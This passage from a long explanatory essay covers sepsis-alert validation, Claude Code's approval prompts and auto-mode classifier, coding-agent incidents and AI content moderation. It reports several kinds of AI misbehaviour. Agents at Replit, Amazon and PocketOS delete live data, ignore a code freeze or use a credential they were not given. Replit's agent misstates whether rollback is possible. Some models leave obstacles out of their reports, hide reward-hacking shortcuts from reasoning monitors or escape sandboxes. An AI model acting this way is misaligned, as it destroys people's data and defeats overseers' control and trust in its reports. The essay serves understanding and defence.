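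Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when they ignored scores recorded after an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. Some easy comparisons also raise the overall AUC, because 68.1% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors already considered ill enough to stay, the AUC was 0.75.

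How researchers count the scores makes an even bigger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used the common method of taking one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then tested hour by hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

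Hospitals that get many alerts often mute them for a few hours after the first. Wong and colleagues also recommend this, but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later warning that comes when the patient needs treatment. Muting can therefore reduce alert fatigue but lose much of the benefit of a better model.

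Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of the second version. The nearest evidence is *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a before-and-after study of Epic's alert in one health system. It covers 86,884 hospital stays before clinicians could see the alert and 14,254 afterwards. Patients died in 1.21% of the later stays, compared with the 1.82% expected without the alert, and received antibiotics in 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%. Both expected figures were estimated from the earlier stays.

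The alert alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of that size. Deaths from all causes fell by a third, and sepsis accounts for only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis deaths. The later period also lasted only four months, and patients or other treatments may have changed. The fall in antibiotic use is still mildly reassuring, because an alert that caused widespread overtreatment would probably have increased it.

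### Who checks whether the model works

Epic builds the model, but hospitals do most of the checking. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the model's design and inputs. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records, trained the model on about 250,000 visits and ran the silent test. Hospitals also set the threshold. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Epic's explanation that each organisation chooses the score at which alerts appear. Penda could adjust its warnings by rewriting a prompt, but a hospital needs data on its own patients before it changes this threshold. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

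Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such model silently before using it, and to budget for local validation and continued monitoring. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that an Epic spokesperson, replying to their review, said Epic gives its customers the same advice. The spokesperson also pointed out that the review mostly covered older models, which is true of its sepsis results.

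This arrangement is easier for large hospitals. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for local retraining. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months, so either one alone would need almost three years to collect enough. Small hospitals are also less likely to have someone like Tarabichi on staff. They could use the model without retraining, as in the test by Tuttle and colleagues, but they would still need to check its alerts. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them independently.

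The work of switching may also slow adoption of the better model. In August 2025, about three years after the second version was released, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

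## Asking programmers to approve each action

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and acts on the programmer's computer, editing files, running commands and connecting to other services until it finishes a task. A wrong command can delete work or expose private data, so early agents asked for permission before most steps. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and in one large test they approved most of the dangerous ones too. Anthropic has since handed most of these decisions in its coding agent, Claude Code, to an automated check.

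### The user as the safeguard

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code originally worked. It could read files freely, but it had to ask before changing a file or running any command except a few harmless ones. As with Penda's red pop-ups, the software made people stop and respond, but safety depended on people following a rule to read each command and refuse the dangerous ones. Under Anthropic's security guidance, users are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

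Penda's pop-ups appeared only when the model detected a serious problem. Claude Code required approval for routine commands too, which could mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

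Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents, and notes that requests show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A short command that starts an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. Users had this problem before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research in which few users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed software.

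Careful programmers are almost as likely as others to approve an agent's actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who did not (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. These are self-reports, but they suggest that warning programmers about the risks would do little to fix the problem.

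### One dangerous command among many requests

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated check's decisions on the same commands. The table is based on Anthropic's counts.

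| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. If a tester had also reviewed every command the check allowed, the share stopped would have risen only to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits the alert fatigue that Ancker and colleagues found among clinicians. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

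There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main result. Anthropic was studying its own product and benefits if people trust it to work with fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the test was about, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for these sessions, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Its separate figures on routine work, described below, make it unlikely that the check scored well just by blocking too much.

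People were much more alert in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

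That test was easier because the requests described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. The actions were also milder than a destructive command, and some people may have been happy to have them done. Still, 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention, and it probably reflects how rare the danger was and how hard the requests were to read.

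Yan's results also suggest that people don't automatically pay more attention when they get fewer requests. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and people decided the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who saw all 18 actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that a system that sends reviewers 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five. A cut from 18 requests to ten may be too small to show such an effect.

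### How the automated check decides

Anthropic calls the replacement auto mode. It introduced the mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most plans that August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code now handles an action:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can ban a command outright or require a person's answer every time. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any shell command.
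2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with some exceptions for protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether the action is safe and matches what the user asked for.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps a persuasive excuse from influencing the decision. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the command, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case before giving a final verdict.

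On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower step cut that rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Hospitals face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases with sepsis alerts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

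A general request is not supposed to count as agreement to a risky action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The classifier treats most risky actions this way, including changing live systems and permanently deleting files that existed before the session. However, no request can override the built-in rule against sending private code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own absolute bans.

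If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the classifier fails to give a verdict, the action does not run.

A sandbox is an environment with preset limits, such as which folders a program may change and which servers it may contact. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program the command starts. The classifier has to assess whether an action is wise, whereas a sandbox restricts what the action can reach, regardless of its purpose. This makes the sandbox predictable, but it cannot distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one inside a folder the agent may change.

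Sandboxes can also spare users many interruptions. *Anthropic's Claude Code is transforming secure code execution with sandboxing* reports that sandboxes cut approval requests by up to 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. But someone has to adjust the sandbox's limits whenever a task needs a new tool or connection.

A sandbox and an automated reviewer can work together. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. The coding tool Cursor also has a mode that combines the two. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once.

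### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

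The comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. At the time, Anthropic was advising people not to rely on auto mode instead of careful review for high-stakes systems. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of them involve systems where an accident is serious.

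The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic's article does not say how often each kind of session was flagged. As a made-up example, suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

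The productivity figures have the same problem. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but they may already have been the heavier users. Auto mode still saves time, because nobody has to click through approval requests. The classifier uses extra computing on each action it reviews. Anthropic no longer charges for this on its individual and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still pay for it.

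### Simon Willison's objections

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in March that a safeguard based on AI is unpredictable by nature and may not give the same answer every time. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

In August, after Anthropic published its test, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a constant stream of actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have largely solved it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

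The 11% of dangerous commands that the check let through matters more as agents do more work. In Anthropic's test, the testers let through 86.4%, nearly eight times as many. If auto mode leads people to run more agents for longer, and those agents attempt eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many will get through as before. A sandbox would limit the damage from those commands, so Willison's argument is a good reason to use one alongside the check, but not to go back to manual approval.

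Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test the check against artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, and the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were deliberately hard cases, so neither figure measures how often the check fails in ordinary work.

The user remains responsible for the actions that run. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Users have a harder time exercising that responsibility in auto mode because they no longer see most actions before they run.

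### Approving a plan instead

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, because a plan describes things that programmers are good at judging. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had interrupted an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had stepped in to stop a risky command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things a user can approve, and that a bare single-line command is the least informative.

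But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that users read plans closely. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, and users can reject a plan just to ask for a better draft. Researchers could test attention by planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users notice it, as Anthropic did with single commands, but nobody appears to have published such a test for plans.

Yan tested another way of replacing many small decisions with a few large ones. Each person in a third group set four standing rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could always allow such actions, never allow them or decide each time. They chose to decide each time for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage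 points less overreach than the people asked to approve each action. A plan for a specific task is easier to judge than a rule for all future spending, so the result may not carry over to plans.

A plan also leaves out many of the commands the agent will later choose. After approving a plan in Claude Code, a programmer can review each edit by hand or let the agent continue in auto mode. With auto mode, the programmer decides whether the approach is right, and the classifier checks the individual commands.

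## Coding agents that delete data

Claude Code's automated check is meant to catch a dangerous command before it runs. A company can also limit what commands can reach, so that a mistake can't destroy anything important. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, coding agents with very broad access deleted live data or part of a running service. The companies involved responded mainly by changing the practices around the agents. Newer models also seem less likely to go beyond the limits of a task, but some of the evidence comes from the models' self-reports.

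### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building a web app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

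Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The software did not enforce either instruction, so, like rules for people, they worked only if they were followed.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the technology writer Vanlightly.

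Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates such an explanation in reply to a question, and the explanation need not match the actual cause of the deletion. The same agent had just given incorrect information about the rollback, and a more trusting user might have given up on the data.

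Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent could then test its changes on a copy without being able to touch customers' records. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change any code. Software would then enforce a freeze like the one Lemkin had asked the agent to follow.

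### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The interruption affected one of 39 geographic regions. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's central claim that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

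According to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the engineer's permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but nobody did. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

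Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" in a public statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. This claim about who was responsible is compatible with Kiro having carried out the deletion, since an agent can use only the permissions someone has given it. Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

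A senior AWS employee saw it differently, telling the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". The employee counted at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable", as The Decoder reports. Amazon denies that a second incident affected AWS. Docker argues that a typing mistake would have been user error, but that giving an autonomous agent a human operator's permissions was a structural decision. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Docker sells tools for isolating software and Amazon benefits if customers trust Kiro.

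Both sides agree that Kiro had too much access. "User error" is a reasonable description if one engineer's settings departed from company policy. But the employees said agents routinely received their operators' permissions, which would make the excess access the company's choice rather than the engineer's mistake. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for all access to live systems, which fits the employees' account better. Neither account explains why Kiro chose such a drastic repair, and narrower permissions would not have changed that choice.

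### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, lost the company's live database to Cursor's coding agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described the incident the next day, posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Together with press reports, the post gives this sequence:

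1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system used for testing, when a login credential did not work.
2. Instead of asking for help, it searched files that had nothing to do with the task. Botcrawl reports that it found an API token there, a key that lets a program give orders to another service. This one controlled the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.
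3. The token was not limited to the staging environment or to particular actions. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, it gave blanket access.
4. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database and all the backups kept at volume level were gone.

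PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup that lacked recent reservations and customer signups. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Railway also patched its safeguards.

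Crane blamed "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway. PocketOS also had some control over the outcome, because the token was in a file that the agent could open. The rental businesses had no control over it, but they had to operate for a weekend without their records.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model that can recite a rule afterwards does not necessarily follow it while working, so adding more rules to the agent's instructions might not have prevented the deletion.

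### Which safeguards would have helped

The table compares four safeguards. Its entries are judgements based on the published accounts. Amazon has not released its internal report on the outage.

| Safeguard | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live data | Would have prevented the deletion | Little help if the task involved a live service | Existed, but the token gave access to both |
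| Credentials limited to the task | Would have prevented the deletion | Probably would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| Backups the agent cannot delete | A rollback recovered the data | Little help, since the main harm was lost service | Off-site copies recovered the data, after a delay |
| A second person's approval | Would have helped only if software enforced it | Might have caught the deletion | Would have helped only if Railway required it |

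Limited credentials work well in all three cases. They also add little effort to each use, because most of the work is in setting them up. In the formula from the first section, that work is more like F, the one-off expense of retraining, than like c, the effort added to each use. The limits need some upkeep. An agent that lacks a permission it needs will stop until someone grants it, and that delay makes it tempting to give the agent a broad token instead.

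Backups limit the damage after everything else has failed, but the older the backup, the more records are lost. If a company makes a backup every T days and a deletion happens at a random moment, it loses T/2 days of records on average and T at most. With daily backups, PocketOS would have been missing at most a day's records, instead of three months' worth, while it waited for Railway. The backups also need separate credentials, or the command that deletes the data may delete them too.

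Having a second person review every change takes time. It also depends on the reviewer's attention, which can fail quickly, as the approval requests in Claude Code showed. But changes to a live system are much rarer than routine commands, so a reviewer is more likely to read them properly.

Some tasks require permission to delete things, so access limits leave a gap that none of these measures fully closes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a published safety assessment, describes an example from a simulation based on internal use. A user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It could not find them, so without asking it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. A credential that allowed the requested deletion could easily have allowed this one too. It would have been better to stop and ask,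 and whether that happens depends largely on the model.

### Models that stay inside the limits

Anthropic has tested its models in a sandbox with deliberate gaps. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Something similar went wrong at PocketOS, where an agent that was stuck on a task used a key it had not been given.

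The fall is large, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in a company's live systems. But the scenarios were built to tempt the model, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often it would do this in ordinary work.

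A company that uses these models can get the improvement by upgrading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than version 5.1's. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. The company still has to check that the new model works with its own software.

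Changes outside the model can also have a large effect. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures applied at the time of use, without retraining, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. The measures it discusses include telling the model what the sandbox is and what its rules are, and giving it a way to report a gap.

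Fixing the practice and fixing the model can multiply each other's effect. Suppose that agents meet 10,000 situations as tempting as Anthropic's test, and that narrow credentials make 90% (a made-up figure) of attempts to use outside access harmless.

| | Broad credentials | Narrow credentials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 (39%) | 3,900 | 390 |
| Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | 310 | 31 |

On these figures, narrowing the old model's credentials helps nearly as much as upgrading the model alone, and doing both leaves 31 harmful attempts. The multiplication assumes the credentials work equally well against both models. That may be too optimistic, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani warn that more capable models are better at escaping a sandbox.

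### A newer model that left out obstacles

An upgrade can also make some behaviour worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

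An omission like this can lead to data loss even if the agent deletes nothing. An agent might report that it has copied a database without mentioning that one file was missing, and a programmer who trusts the report might then delete the original. Backups would help only if someone notices the missing file before the backups expire.

OpenAI reduced these omissions substantially by adding instructions to Codex. This practice fix is much quicker than retraining, but it only protects people who use Codex. A company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write and test its own instructions, just as an operator who moves Whisper to vLLM has to replace the missing silence threshold. Instructions can also fail, as Lemkin's did, so OpenAI will have to keep checking that they work as the models change.

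### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut by earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

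In simplified form, the model was training to increase

S − λD

where S is its score on the task, D is how clearly its reasoning reveals a shortcut, and λ is the size of the penalty. The model can reduce D by taking fewer shortcuts. It can also go on taking them and stop writing about them, which protects S as well.

The second thing seems to have happened. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judged by the first figure alone, the run would have looked like a success. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions.

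If those features roughly track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

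Written reasoning may be becoming less reliable for other reasons too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer who retrains an agent to stop deleting data should therefore count the deletions in the test system's own logs, which the agent must not be able to edit.

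## Wrongful removals in content moderation

Social media companies use AI classifiers to find abusive posts, but the classifiers also flag posts that break no rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of posts a day in December 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Some mistakes happen because a classifier learned from badly labelled examples, and a developer can correct the labels and retrain it. Others depend on how certain the company needs to be to remove a post. Meta began requiring more certainty in 2025, and has since reported far fewer wrongful removals in the United States but also more violent content on Facebook.

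### Harmless tweets in African American English

African American English is a variety of English spoken by many African Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows how a moderation tool can wrongly rate it as toxic. Perspective, a scoring program from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

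Sap and colleagues trained two classifiers, each on a large set of tweets labelled by paid online workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the kind typical of white Americans' tweets. The second wrongly flagged as abusive 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English and 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

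The opposite error was more common for white-aligned English. The second classifier passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that the workers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the false flags. The first classifier agreed with the workers' labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Given its false flags, it could score so well on the African American English tweets only if the workers had marked nearly nine in ten of them as offensive. A classifier that calls almost everything offensive will usually match such labels.

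The pattern also appeared in tweets from outside the two collections. Among 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In a smaller set of tweets by users who had stated their race, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the user was African American. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that neither group writes more offensive tweets on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

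### What the labellers knew

The classifiers had learned the bias from labels people had assigned. In the first collection, the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. They asked three separate groups of online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The third was prompted to think about the author's likely race.

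For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers in the first group were "yes", compared with 33.1% in the group that saw the dialect note and 30.1% in the group prompted to think about race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, "yes" answers fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race prompt. They fell only to 23.2% with the dialect note, a difference that could have been due to chance.

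The note is an easy practice fix made while building the model, but it may not have improved every worker's judgement. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can sometimes add to labellers' biases.

Labels also depend on who the labellers are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap and others, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. The study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these labellers' ratings than to those of people who scored lower. A note about dialect is unlikely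 to correct both of the labellers' errors.

### Correcting the labels

The skin cancer network learned from ink in the photographs, a misleading feature, but here the labels themselves are often wrong, so a method that treats them as correct can remove only part of the bias. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several such methods with correcting the labels, using about 86,000 tweets from the second collection.

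One method trained the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input was the tweet's dialect. The simple model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which encouraged the main classifier to use other features, and the researchers discarded the simple model after training. Another method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy examples. The researchers left out adversarial training, which is close to the gradient reversal used against ink, because an earlier study had found only small improvements from it.

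To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues took the 8,260 tweets in African American English that carried a toxic label and did the following:

1. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each tweet in white-aligned English.
2. They ran a toxicity classifier on the rewritten version.
3. If the classifier found that version harmless, they changed the label of the original tweet to harmless.
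4. They trained a new classifier on the corrected collection.

This changed 954 labels, about 12% of the total. The table shows the results. Its last two columns come from a separate set of tweets by users who had stated their race.

| Training method | Harmless African American English tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
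| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Training on the hardest tweets removed many of the false flags but barely changed the gap between white and African American authors, which went from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Correcting the labels reduced the gap to 3.7 points, the best result of any method tested, but about two-thirds of the gap remained.

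The new classifier agreed slightly less often with the labels in the test set. Those labels contain the same bias as the originals, so part of the apparent loss may come from cases where the classifier corrected the labellers' mistakes. A company that judged the retrained model by its overall score might reject it because of this lower agreement.

Zhou and colleagues warn against using their shortcut in practice because GPT-3's training data probably included little African American English, and the model can add offensive language of its own. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. The team recommends hiring speakers of the dialect or experts in it to label the tweets. Rereading 8,260 tweets would be manageable for a large company.

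They also tried to make a classifier rely less on swear words, with worse results. False flags on harmless tweets with swearing fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false flags on harmless mentions of groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. This is another case of over-invariance, because swearing is often a sign of abuse and a classifier that ignores it loses useful information.

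### Moderation by large language models

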